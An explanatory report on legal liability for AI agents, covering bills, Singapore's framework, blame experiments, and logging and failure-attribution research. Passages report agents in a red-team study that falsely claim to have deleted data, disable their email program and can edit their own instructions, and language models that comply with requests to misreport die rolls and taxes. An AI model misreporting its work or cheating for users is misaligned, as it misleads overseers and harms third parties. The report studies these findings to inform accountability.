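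Warner's bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. In the firm's example, someone asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a room that costs much more than they expected. The user, the hotel, the booking site and the agent's provider could each argue that another should pay.

The AI Kill Switch Act deals with catastrophes, for which compensation would come too late. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill, which Lieu, a Democrat, sponsors with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to shut their models down, report certain incidents and preserve forensic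 records. A company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. These penalties are a more credible threat than a lawsuit over a disaster nobody could pay for, because they begin before the disaster.

### Singapore's emphasis on the deployer

Singapore takes a different approach from the AI LEAD Act. In January 2026 its government published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, voluntary guidance for organisations that put agents to work, whether they build the agents or buy them. The framework recommends that an organisation:

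- assess the risks first, and limit the agent's tools, data access and freedom to act;
- make named people accountable, and require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions;
- test the agent before use, introduce it gradually and monitor it; and
- tell users what the agent can do, and train them where necessary.

It divides the work within the organisation among senior managers, product teams, security staff and users, and advises the organisation to set out suppliers' obligations in contracts. In the manuscript case, the university would be expected to decide who approves sending attachments to outsiders before giving anyone the agent. Under the AI LEAD Act, by contrast, a court would usually dismiss the university from the case if the developer could pay.

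The framework creates no new right to compensation, and organisations remain accountable for their agents under existing law. Its division of labour makes sense for limits that only the deployer can set, such as which files the agent may open. It is less suited to faults in the model, which a university cannot see or repair. A small organisation may also have little power to negotiate a contract with a large developer.

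The table compares the laws and proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who must do what beforehand | Who pays afterwards | Is care a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers design for oversight and logging; deployers oversee, monitor and keep logs | Whoever breaks a duty pays a fine; no compensation for victims | Partly: it can reduce a fine |
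| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | No separate list of duties, but breaking safety rules creates a presumption of defect | Mainly the manufacturer | No, unless nobody could have discovered the defect |
| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Nothing new | Whoever is liable under existing law | Yes, in negligence; "the AI acted autonomously" is not |
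| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Proposed | Developers put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place | Developers, and operators who knew of the danger | Yes, for developers |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Discussion draft | No specific duties reported | Developers | No |
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Proposed | Developers take care over design and warnings | Developers; deployers who modify or misuse the system, or if the developer cannot pay | Only for some claims |
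| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Proposed | Deployers keep inventories and tamper-proof logs, mostly voluntarily | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI AGENT Act (Warner) | Proposed | Providers register, and their agents act prudently and keep records | Providers may pay penalties; losses from agents' mistakes not covered | Certification creates a presumption of compliance |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Proposed | Large developers stay able to shut models down, report incidents and preserve records | Developers pay penalties; compensation not covered | Not covered |
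| Singapore's framework | Published; voluntary | Deployers limit, test and monitor agents and name accountable people | Whoever is liable under existing law | Depends on existing law |

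## Experiments on how people judge care and blame

Many of these laws leave the final decision to someone who already knows about the harm. Jurors, for example, know that an accident happened when they decide whether the developer took reasonable care beforehand. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested how people make such judgments, usually by giving randomly assigned groups slightly different versions of the same story.

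The experiments measure whom people blame, and people may blame the wrong party. But if two groups judge the same conduct differently, and nothing in the stories they were given justifies the difference, at least one group is mistaken.

### A flood judged before and after it happened

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford undergraduates whether a city should pay an operator to watch a drawbridge in winter. The operator could raise the bridge if ice or loose boats got stuck under it and dammed the river. Hiring the operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause about $1 million of damage. Under the Hand formula, the city should hire the operator if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

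Every student listened to a half-hour recording with essentially the same testimony. The river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but never as high as the new bridge. One group heard the testimony at a planning meeting, before any flood. The others heard it at a trial, after the city had decided not to have an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to consider only what the city could have known when it decided. In one version of the trial, the judge also warned them about hindsight and asked them to imagine how things might have turned out differently.

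| When the students judged | Question | Answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| Before any flood | Should the city hire an operator? | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| After the flood | Is the city liable for not hiring one? | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| After the flood, with the warning | Is the city liable for not hiring one? | 14 of 25 (56%) |

If the city had followed the advice of three quarters of the first group, most of the second group would have ruled against it. This is an example of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was. The warning made almost no difference.

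If courts judge as these students did, a developer may be liable for leaving out a precaution that was not worth its cost, which would make negligence more like strict liability. Kamin and Rachlinski expect people who anticipate this to spend too much on precautions. The problem could be worse for a new AI agent, because it has no 60-year record to lower jurors' estimates of the risk.

The groups were small, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The students also decided alone, whereas jurors deliberate, and nobody told them that the bakery had the burden of proof. A trial, unlike a planning meeting, may encourage people to look for someone to blame. The first group may also have been the one that was wrong, since people may underestimate disasters that have not happened yet.

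Knowing the outcome can also help us judge how large a risk was. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for failing to consider systematically when an outcome is evidence of the earlier risk or of the quality of a decision. Suppose we think the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, so our average estimate is 10%. If a flood comes in the first year, the higher figure becomes three times as likely as the lower one, and our estimate should rise to 12.5%. We can learn even more from an accident involving a new AI agent whose risks are very uncertain. But the city made its decision before the flood, so the higher estimate does not prove that it was careless.

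A specific duty, such as keeping an agent's logs for six months, leaves less room for hindsight bias because a court can check compliance without estimating any probability.

### Doctors who follow or overrule AI

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors judge people who work with AI. In the study's scenarios, an AI system recommends a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less risk of liability.

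The researchers ran the experiment in March 2020 and analysed answers from 1,356 American adults. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts don't use juries for these cases and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

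| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Give this dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Give this dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Unusual | Give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In a 2020 experiment, people rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 1.22 points higher if the AI system had recommended that dose. The system's recommendation raised ratings by the same amount for a doctor who gave the unusual dose. Giving the standard dose rather than the unusual one raised ratings by only 0.68 points. These results suggest that doctors gain little protection by rejecting unusual AI advice, although some legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following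 it.

The newer American results are in the same direction, but the benefit of agreeing with the AI system was smaller, at 0.42 points. We cannot tell whether attitudes changed, because the two studies recruited people through different survey companies. Both studies excluded many people who failed attention or comprehension checks, and both used a short written case with no lawyers or competing experts.

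A doctor who overrules an AI system may deserve a lower rating, since the disagreement was a reason to check again. But participants do not learn from the story how carefully the doctor checked. If jurors reward agreement for its own sake, doctors have a reason to approve whatever the system recommends, which makes their approval a poor safeguard.

A study of how people judge radiologists raises the same concern. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article by the radiology AI vendor AZmed, reports the results. When the AI had found the brain bleed, 73% of participants held the radiologist liable, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, the figures were 79% and 64%. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities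 for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that radiologists may be worse off legally if they miss something AI found than if they miss it without using AI.

Telling participants how often the AI system was wrong reduced the 73% to 49%. This seems right, because a warning from a system that often gives false alarms is a weaker reason to change one's mind. A deployer who wants to be judged fairly should therefore keep records of an agent's false alarms as well as its successes.

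Bernstein's group later tested whether a first reading without AI changes how people judge a radiologist's error. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a case in which an AI system correctly flags a brain scan, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient then receives a blood-thinning drug and suffers irreversible brain damage. Some participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI result, and others read that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI result and then with it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had looked once, and 53% when the radiologist had looked twice.

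Looking first without AI is a real precaution because it makes the radiologist form an independent opinion. It also takes more time, and in this case it did not help the patient. A radiologist who only glanced at the scan the first time, so as to be able to tell a jury about it, might benefit just as much. Baum and colleagues call this problem oversight theatre. AJMC (2026), a news site for the managed-care industry, points out that we also do not know whether a second reading would protect radiologists when the AI system misses the abnormality.

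### Drivers and cars that both make mistakes

A driver may share control with a car, whereas a doctor who takes advice still makes the decision. Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) studied how people assign blame when control is shared in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. They described cars with a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Each driver was a human or a machine, and in every story the car killed a pedestrian. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

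In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the backup driver swerved into the pedestrian. People blamed the driver who made the mistake, whether human or machine. In the first experiment, with 786 Americans, that driver scored between 81 and 87, and the other driver scored between 16 and 22.

In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup driver failed to swerve away, so both made a mistake. The average ratings below come from *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the article.

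| Main driver | Backup driver | Main driver's rating | Backup driver's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The machine made the same mistake in every row where it appears, but people's blame ratings for it were 10 to 15 points lower when its partner was human. This difference is hard to justify, because participants rated each driver separately and so did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame. If people judge AI agents in the same way, a developer could be blamed less by adding a human approver, even one who can do very little.

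People also gave some blame to humans who had no control. In a second experiment, the passenger in a fully automated car received a blame score of 33 when the car failed to swerve. Perhaps participants thought that anyone who gets into such a car accepts some of the risk.

However, the difference between human and machine drivers shrank considerably in later experiments. Humans scored about 17 points higher than machines in the first two experiments and 11 points higher in the fourth, which presented the crash as a newspaper article. The fifth used the same kind of article with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, and the difference was 2.6 points. The change of sample probably explains much of that last drop.

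Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient with car makers when both drivers make mistakes, and suggest that national safety standards may be necessary. They note that American car makers had little incentive to protect passengers in a crash until the law required it. A difference of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale is a weak reason for such standards, though there may be other good ones. Real jurors would also hear far more about the crash than the participants did, and would have to agree on a verdict.

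### Human and AI judgments on bail

People may blame a machine without thinking that it had the same duties as a human. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) tested this with two groups of about 200 Americans. Each participant read about eight real defendants from Florida whom a court had to release on bail or keep in jail. In one experiment, a human or an AI program advised the judge, who always followed the advice. In the other, the human or the program made the decision.

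Participants then rated statements about the human or the program on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The table shows how much more strongly they agreed when the statement was about a human.

| Statement about the human or program | As advisor | As decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Has the authority to prevent harm | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Has the necessary skills | 0.65 | 0.80 |
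| Has the task of preventing harm | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Should make sure that harm does not happen | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17 | no clear difference |
| Caused the outcome | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Deserves blame | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Should compensate those harmed | no clear difference | no clear difference |

("Harm" here means either a new crime or a violation of the defendant's rights, depending on which version a participant received.)

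The first four statements are about authority, ability and duties before an event. People attributed more of these to humans but did not clearly blame humans more afterwards. This fits poorly with Duff's thesis as a description of how people think, because the thesis implies that someone with fewer duties has less to answer for. It does not refute the thesis as an account of how people *ought* to think. The difference in duties was also fairly small, and larger samples might have shown a difference in blame.

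Participants blamed humans and AI programs to a similar degree, but did not blame either much. They agreed least with the statements about blame and compensation, and most with the statement that the human or program should justify itself. They seem to expect an explanation even when they are not eager to blame anyone, much as Kiener thinks they should. They expected this of AI programs too, but that does not settle whether a program can answer for what it does.

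The survey did not ask about the program's developer or the court that chose to use it, so a participant who thought somebody should take the blame could only choose how much to give the program. Awad and Levine suggest that people who blamed a car in their own study may have had its maker in mind, or may have meant only that the car caused the death, as when we blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes.

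The bail results seem compatible with the driving results. The driving experiments found clearly more blame for the human than for the machine only when both made a mistake. When just one of them did, people blamed humans and machines about equally, as they did in the bail experiments. Lima and colleagues did not ask participants to divide responsibility for one decision between a human and a program.

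### Instructions that leave the cheating to a machine

People may also behave differently before any harm occurs if a machine will do the work. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid Americans to report ten rolls of a die. They paid one cent for a reported 1 and six cents for a reported 6, so people could make money by lying. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple computer program do it. The first experiment had 597 participants. Results were very similar in the second, which let its 801 participants choose whether to delegate.

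| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the program an exact rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they can avoid spelling out what they want, because they can then keep seeing themselves as honest. Someone who cheats by writing a rule must give the program an explicit instruction to lie, such as reporting a 6 when the die shows a 2, but someone who turns the dial towards profit never has to mention lying.

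Part of the difference may come from how the researchers counted. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so even a slight turn towards profit classed someone as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers looked at the reported numbers instead. The larger limitation is that participants could gain only a few cents by cheating, and the only loss was to the researchers' budget.

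Köbis and colleagues separately tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how people usually instruct today's AI agents. They had 390 people write instructions for a human and for a language model. By the writers' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as when people set exact rules and far less than when they used the dial. Independent readers put the figure at 40%. There was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than humans. In a later experiment on reporting income for tax, people wanted the machine to declare slightly less of their earnings (82.9%) than the human (85.0%).

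The humans and machines differed much more in how they responded. When the instructions asked for full cheating, human agents complied in only about 25% to 40% of cases, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) complied in about 95% of cases in the die task and 60% in the tax-report task. Adding a general reminder about fairness and integrity often made little difference. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. These models are now old, so current ones may refuse more often.

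Both developers and deployers can act on these results in advance. A developer can avoid controls that let users ask for profit without saying how to get it. A deployer can rule out particular kinds of dishonesty instead of trusting the agent to object as a human employee might. Someone who is responsible, in Goodin's sense, for an accurate tax return can't excuse an inaccurate one by saying "I only told it to maximise profit". But if the law makes users liable only for what they knew their agent would do, they have a reason to keep their instructions vague.

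Vague instructions may still be harder to deny when the agent is a machine. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A dial setting or a typed instruction can stay in a log, while a manager's spoken hint to lie may leave no record.

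## What agent logs record and how well they identify a cause

A typed instruction to an agent is useful evidence only if somebody has kept it. Developers and deployers have a duty to keep logs before anything goes wrong, usually without knowing which entries will matter. After a harm, those logs are often the best evidence of what the agent did and how carefully people supervised it. For example, a research leader can answer for a leaked manuscript with an agenda and inspection records, as Baum and colleagues propose, only if there was a log to inspect.

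### One record of the misdirected manuscript

Suppose the mail agent forwards the manuscript on a Tuesday morning. A good record of that one action might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Whose care it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:42:07 | Both: what each already knew about the agent's faults |
| Agent and model version | Mail agent 4.2, installed on 2 March, and the exact version of its model | Developer: whether it had tested this version |
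| Acting for | The research leader, confirmed by login | Deployer: who had the job of supervising the agent |
| Instruction | "Answer routine questions about our work", with version 3 of the leader's agenda | Deployer: whether the instructions covered confidential files |
| Permission | Read all mail, attach any file, write to any address (default settings) | Both: the developer chose the defaults and the leader kept them |
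| Tool call (the agent's command to other software) | Send an email to the correspondent with the manuscript attached | Developer: whether the agent followed its instructions |
| Result | The mail server accepted the message at 10:42:08 | Developer: whether the software left any time to stop it |
| Human approval | Not required and not given | Both: the developer designed the approval step and the leader decided when to use it |

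This record does not show whether the agent had read the collaborator's note asking for discretion. To find out, an investigator needs a record of every message the agent opened before sending the file. The developer has more to explain if the agent read the note and sent the file anyway, while the leader has more to explain if the note was in a folder that the leader had closed to the agent.

Without those earlier records, investigators may be unable to find the cause, however good their methods. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CatchBench* that a sparse record and a weak analysis method lead to the same low score, so a failed investigation does not by itself show which one caused the failure.

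The log would also have to record each requester's role to show that most of the meeting requests the agent refused came from students.

### Detecting later changes

After a leak, somebody might want to change "not given" to "given". Engineers can make such changes detectable with a *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a text. Changing even one letter of the text produces a different code, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same code. In a chained log, each record includes the hash of the previous record. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

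| Record | Contents | Hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Opened the correspondent's question | 5d20 | 7c1e |
| 42 | Sent the manuscript; approval not given | 7c1e | b93a |
| 43 | Filed the conversation | b93a | 40f6 |

If somebody edits record 42, its hash changes, for example to e815, and no longer matches the original hash, b93a, stored in record 43. Whoever controls the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes too, so the deployer should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, who can check it against the log.

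Chaining protects only what is in the log. If the software never recorded sending the manuscript, the remaining records still form a valid chain. If it recorded an approval that was never given, the chain preserves the false entry. To find such errors, an investigator has to compare the log with an independent source. For example, if the mail server sent 312 messages for the agent that day and the agent's log contains 311, the log is missing one.

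### Agents that wrongly report success

An agent's own account is a poor source for the "result" field. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a handful of agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source system for personal assistants, and had email accounts, file storage and access to a chat service. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Some of these agents said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible.

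In one case, an agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program without reliably checking that the sensitive information was gone. An owner who read only the agent's report could have believed the information was safe.

The researchers were looking for failures, so their study does not show how often agents make false reports in ordinary use. But the study is a good reason to take the result from the system that carried out the action, which in the manuscript's case is the mail server.

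The study also suggests keeping the log where the agent cannot change it. OpenClaw agents were supposed only to add to their daily notes, but they could edit those files, as well as their own operating instructions. The notes are therefore not an adequate audit trail, though they may help an agent remember its work.

The "acting for" field needs similar care, because the name on a message does not prove who sent it. Shapira and colleagues list identity spoofing among the weaknesses they found. They also note that the American standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity, authorisation and security among its priorities. If the leader's agent sent the manuscript to a co-author's agent, which forwarded it to a stranger, shared identifiers would let an investigator follow the file from one log to the next without guessing whether two names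 referred to the same agent.

### Using records before and during a task

The "permission" field can be useful before the agent does anything. *CatchBench* tested automated methods on 1,187 agent configurations to see whether they could find permissions that the task did not need. It scored them from 0 to 1 for finding the excess permissions without false alarms. Flagging every permission scored 0.601, and the best method, an AI model, scored 0.695. A tool like this might have flagged the mail agent's permission to attach any file, but it would probably have flagged some necessary permissions too.

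The test data also had a flaw. In one of the six sources, the necessary permission always came first in the list, so a rule that looked only at the order found all 510 excess permissions with no false alarms. Zhao and colleagues disclosed the flaw and reported results for each source separately.

A program can read an agent's log during a run and estimate whether the run will fail. The best method, applied at several stages of 376 software-repair runs, gave a failing run a higher risk score than a successful one in about 82% of comparisons. Guessing would achieve 50%. For 660 customer-service runs, the method's figure was about 65%. Such warnings could help a deployer choose which runs to watch, but they would be a weak basis for stopping an agent automatically.

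### Naming the component and the step

Most research on logs concerns *failure attribution*, which means identifying the component and step that caused a failure. Researchers often call that component the "responsible agent", but they mean only that the error came from it.

The Who&When benchmark made this task measurable in 2025. It contains 184 logs from systems in which several AI agents worked together and failed. People labeled the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This definition closely resembles Parker and colleagues' test for passive responsibility, applied to single steps.

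*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, one component retrieved a table that included the film *Demon Slayer*. At step 16, another component left that film out of its comparison, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. Step 16 was the decisive step because the table was correct and the final answer only repeated the earlier mistake.

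When Who&When appeared, the best scores were 53.5% for naming the component and 14.2% for naming the step. Newer methods do much better. Deng and colleagues' method maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects, and then uses an AI model to choose the decisive error. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also maps influences between steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well recent models do with simple prompts.

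| Method | Logs | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores in 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| DeFA with the model GLM-5.2 | All 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Influence graph with Claude Opus 5 | Short | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Influence graph with Claude Opus 5 | Long | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 with a simple prompt | Short | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 with a simple prompt | Long | 82.1% | 35.7% |

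The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29. In nearly half of the long logs in the last row, Opus 5 named the right component but the wrong step. If different companies had built the components, that could be enough to decide which company to question first, but it would not show which precaution was missing.

The 82.1% may also be partly luck, because the percentages are consistent with a test on only 28 long logs. When the same model examined long logs step by step in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, it identified the right component in 58.6% of them and the right step in 25.9%.

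Methods that miss the exact step often come close, which helps if a person will check the answer. When GLM-5.2 read the whole log at once, it identified the exact step in only 17.9% of cases but came within three steps in 68.5%. Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps in 71.7%, so its advantage is mostly in finding the exact step. An investigator willing to read seven steps (the one identified and three on either side) may gain little from it.

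A model may give a wrong answer even when the log contains enough information to find the right step. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small models as they read the logs. For one model, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. The model had apparently encoded useful information that it did not use in its answer.

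*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the step that caused a failure is often not unique, and that analysts may reasonably blame different steps. The declined meetings are an extreme example, since no single refusal deprived the student of supervision. The leaked manuscript is difficult for another reason. The agent succeeded at its task of answering the correspondent, so a tool that looks for failed tasks might never examine that log.

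### Planted and natural errors

Scores are much higher when researchers plant the errors. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying part of a successful run exactly and then adding one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it includes only cases in which the added error turned success into failure. The cause of each failure is therefore better established than in the original benchmark, where people inferred it from the log.

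In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to compare the wording of different steps within the same log. It found the exact step at fault in 90.9% of 6,257 text logs with planted errors. It did so in only 27.1% of 218 natural failures from the collection described in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), even after they retrained it on other failures from that collection. Choosing a step at random would have been right in 8.7%.

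Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a likely reason for part of this difference. In logs from one system in *Who&When Pro*, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the planted error. A rule that always chose the last step with reasoning therefore identified the error 99.7% of the time, without using the content of the reasoning. In logs from a second system, where the reasoning continued, a classifier still found 95.2% of the errors by reading each step in isolation, without checking it against the others as a human investigator would.

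Models that Xu and Gao trained on the first system's logs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points, though they had started below 60%.

The problem also affected a benchmark that mixes planted and natural errors. A program that read one turn at a time and the older model GPT-4.1 had the same overall score, but the program found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Real accidents involve natural errors, which GPT-4.1 found more often, but a court or company that relied on overall scores would have no reason to prefer it.

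Experience with one system may not carry over to another either. When Duan and colleagues tested their program on kinds of agent system absent from its training data, it found 49.0% of the planted errors, slightly fewer than the 49.4% that always choosing the last step would have found.

### Very long logs

Agents that work for hours produce logs far longer than those in Who&When. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, collected 50 failed runs with a median log length of 286,000 tokens (short pieces of text). For each run, people labelled the first consequential error and recorded whether the fault lay with the model, the software around it, the working environment or the grading. These categories help assign responsibility, since different people often look after each part.

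AI models tended to settle on a plausible explanation before they had read enough. The researchers therefore prompted them three more times to challenge their answer and look for evidence they had not examined. This raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 0.471 to 0.608, where 1 is perfect, while asking it only to reconsider raised the score to 0.479. For GPT-5.5, both kinds of prompt raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569. On short logs, where the models had already read most of the evidence, extra rounds often led them to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

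Raj and colleagues report that the human investigators who studied the Hugging Face break-in recovered more than 70,000 agent messages and files, and found evidence they had previously missed each time they reread them.

### Running the agent again

All these methods analyze a finished log, which alone may not be enough to distinguish a cause from something that merely happened at the same time. If the mail agent sorted an unusually large number of messages just before it leaked the manuscript, for example, the workload might have caused the leak or been a coincidence.

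Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that investigators should test explanations that attribute an agent's mistake to its history. Investigators would restore the agent to its state before the mistake, change only the part of its history that they suspect, and let it continue. For example, if an agent leaked a manuscript after a busy morning and keeps leaking it when investigators substitute a quiet one, the workload was probably not the cause.

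An agent is difficult to restore exactly. In one experiment, researchers saved a program's state at 24 points while it worked with tools that failed at random. Hashes confirmed that the restored copies were identical, and the copies then behaved identically to each other. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time.

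The saved state had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original run. A hash can confirm that a copy matches the saved state, but not that the saved state included everything relevant. The experiment used a fixed program instead of an AI model, and the final outcome of the task never differed, so it is still unclear how much such differences matter in practice.

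Investigators may be unable to rerun an agent exactly if its model runs on the developer's servers. They would then have to rerun it many times and compare how often the harm occurs. This requires the same model version, which the developer may already have withdrawn. Preserving useful evidence therefore includes keeping old versions available for a time.

### Calculating responsibility from the record

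Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want people to use execution records to calculate responsibility. By *provenance* they mean a record of how an outcome came about, including which parties supplied the components involved. They define a party's causal contribution as

κ = Pr(harm in the actual run) − Pr(harm without that party's relevant decisions).

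Suppose engineers rerun the mail agent 100 times for each of three versions of the case. The manuscript leaks 90 times with the original settings, 10 times if the developer's software pauses before sending files to outsiders, and 40 times if the leader's agenda has a rule on confidential work. The developer's contribution is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the leader's is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

A contribution counts towards responsibility only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Hu and colleagues judge this by what a reasonably informed person in the same role should have expected, so developers cannot avoid responsibility by failing to document or test their product. Each party's share is proportional to its contribution. If both parties could have foreseen the leak and nobody else is responsible, the developer's share is 0.8/1.3, or about 62%, and the leader's is about 38%.

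If the leader could not have foreseen the leak, the leader's share is zero. The definitions do not determine whether the developer then bears all the responsibility. Institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or monitoring, may bear some of it, but the formula does not specify how much. Shares that add up to a total also suit compensation better than explanation, which Kiener thinks each party owes in full.

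The records can provide evidence for the probabilities, but Hu and colleagues accept that people must judge foreseeability, authority and obligation. In the manuscript case, people would have to decide whether a sensible leader should have expected a leak, whether the leader was entitled to let software read the collaborator's work, and whether the duty of confidence covered early drafts. Hu and colleagues want people to make and document such decisions before deploying an agent.

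Their condition for deployment has five parts:

- Somebody has documented how all the components depend on one another.
- Tests cover every combination of components that might operate together.
- Each party has set out its obligations and the limits within which it can intervene.
- People have practised the plans for responding to incidents.
- The deployer has checked with users that the procedure for obtaining their consent works.

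The second part is probably unachievable for a general-purpose agent. Twenty tools can form more than a million combinations, and an agent that chooses its own steps might use any of them. A university could more realistically test the combinations that give the agent access to confidential files and a way to send them out.

Hu and colleagues also tested programs that estimate the risk of failure from an unfinished log. In one set of web-browsing tasks, a badly chosen search query was a warning sign, with a risk score of 0.51. They suggest that the search tool's developer failed to set proper limits. That may be right, but the score shows only that such queries often precede failure. Attributing the failures to the developer requires a separate argument, and preferably a rerun with better limits.

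The tribunal in *Moffatt* held Air Canada responsible without learning what kind of chatbot the airline used, so the claim that explicit provenance is a necessary condition for responsible agentic AI goes too far. Detailed records matter more when several parties contributed to a harm and each can plausibly blame another.

### Privacy, cost and control of the log

A complete log of the mail agent's work would contain students' personal problems, journalists' questions and the confidential manuscript itself. If the log leaked, it could do more damage than the original email. The deployer can reduce this risk by keeping the contents of messages in a separate store that few people can open, and putting only their hashes in the main log. It can later delete the contents without breaking the hash chain. However, if the collaborator complains after the deletion, an investigator may be able to confirm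 which file the agent sent but not read the note that came with it.

Logs take up storage, and somebody also has to examine them. Simple programs can help with little computation. Duan and colleagues' program typically takes about nine milliseconds per log on an ordinary processor, though a person would still need to check its answers.

Hu and colleagues respond to the objection that their requirements would slow useful deployments and favour large companies by arguing that lack of trust is the main obstacle to using agents, and that good records would help to build it. This may persuade a hospital that wants to reassure its patients, but it does not help a small research group pay for the software. The group could keep full records of actions it cannot undo, such as sending files outside the project, and brief records of everything else. The brief records should still include who asked and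 what the agent decided, because otherwise nobody will find the pattern of declined meetings.

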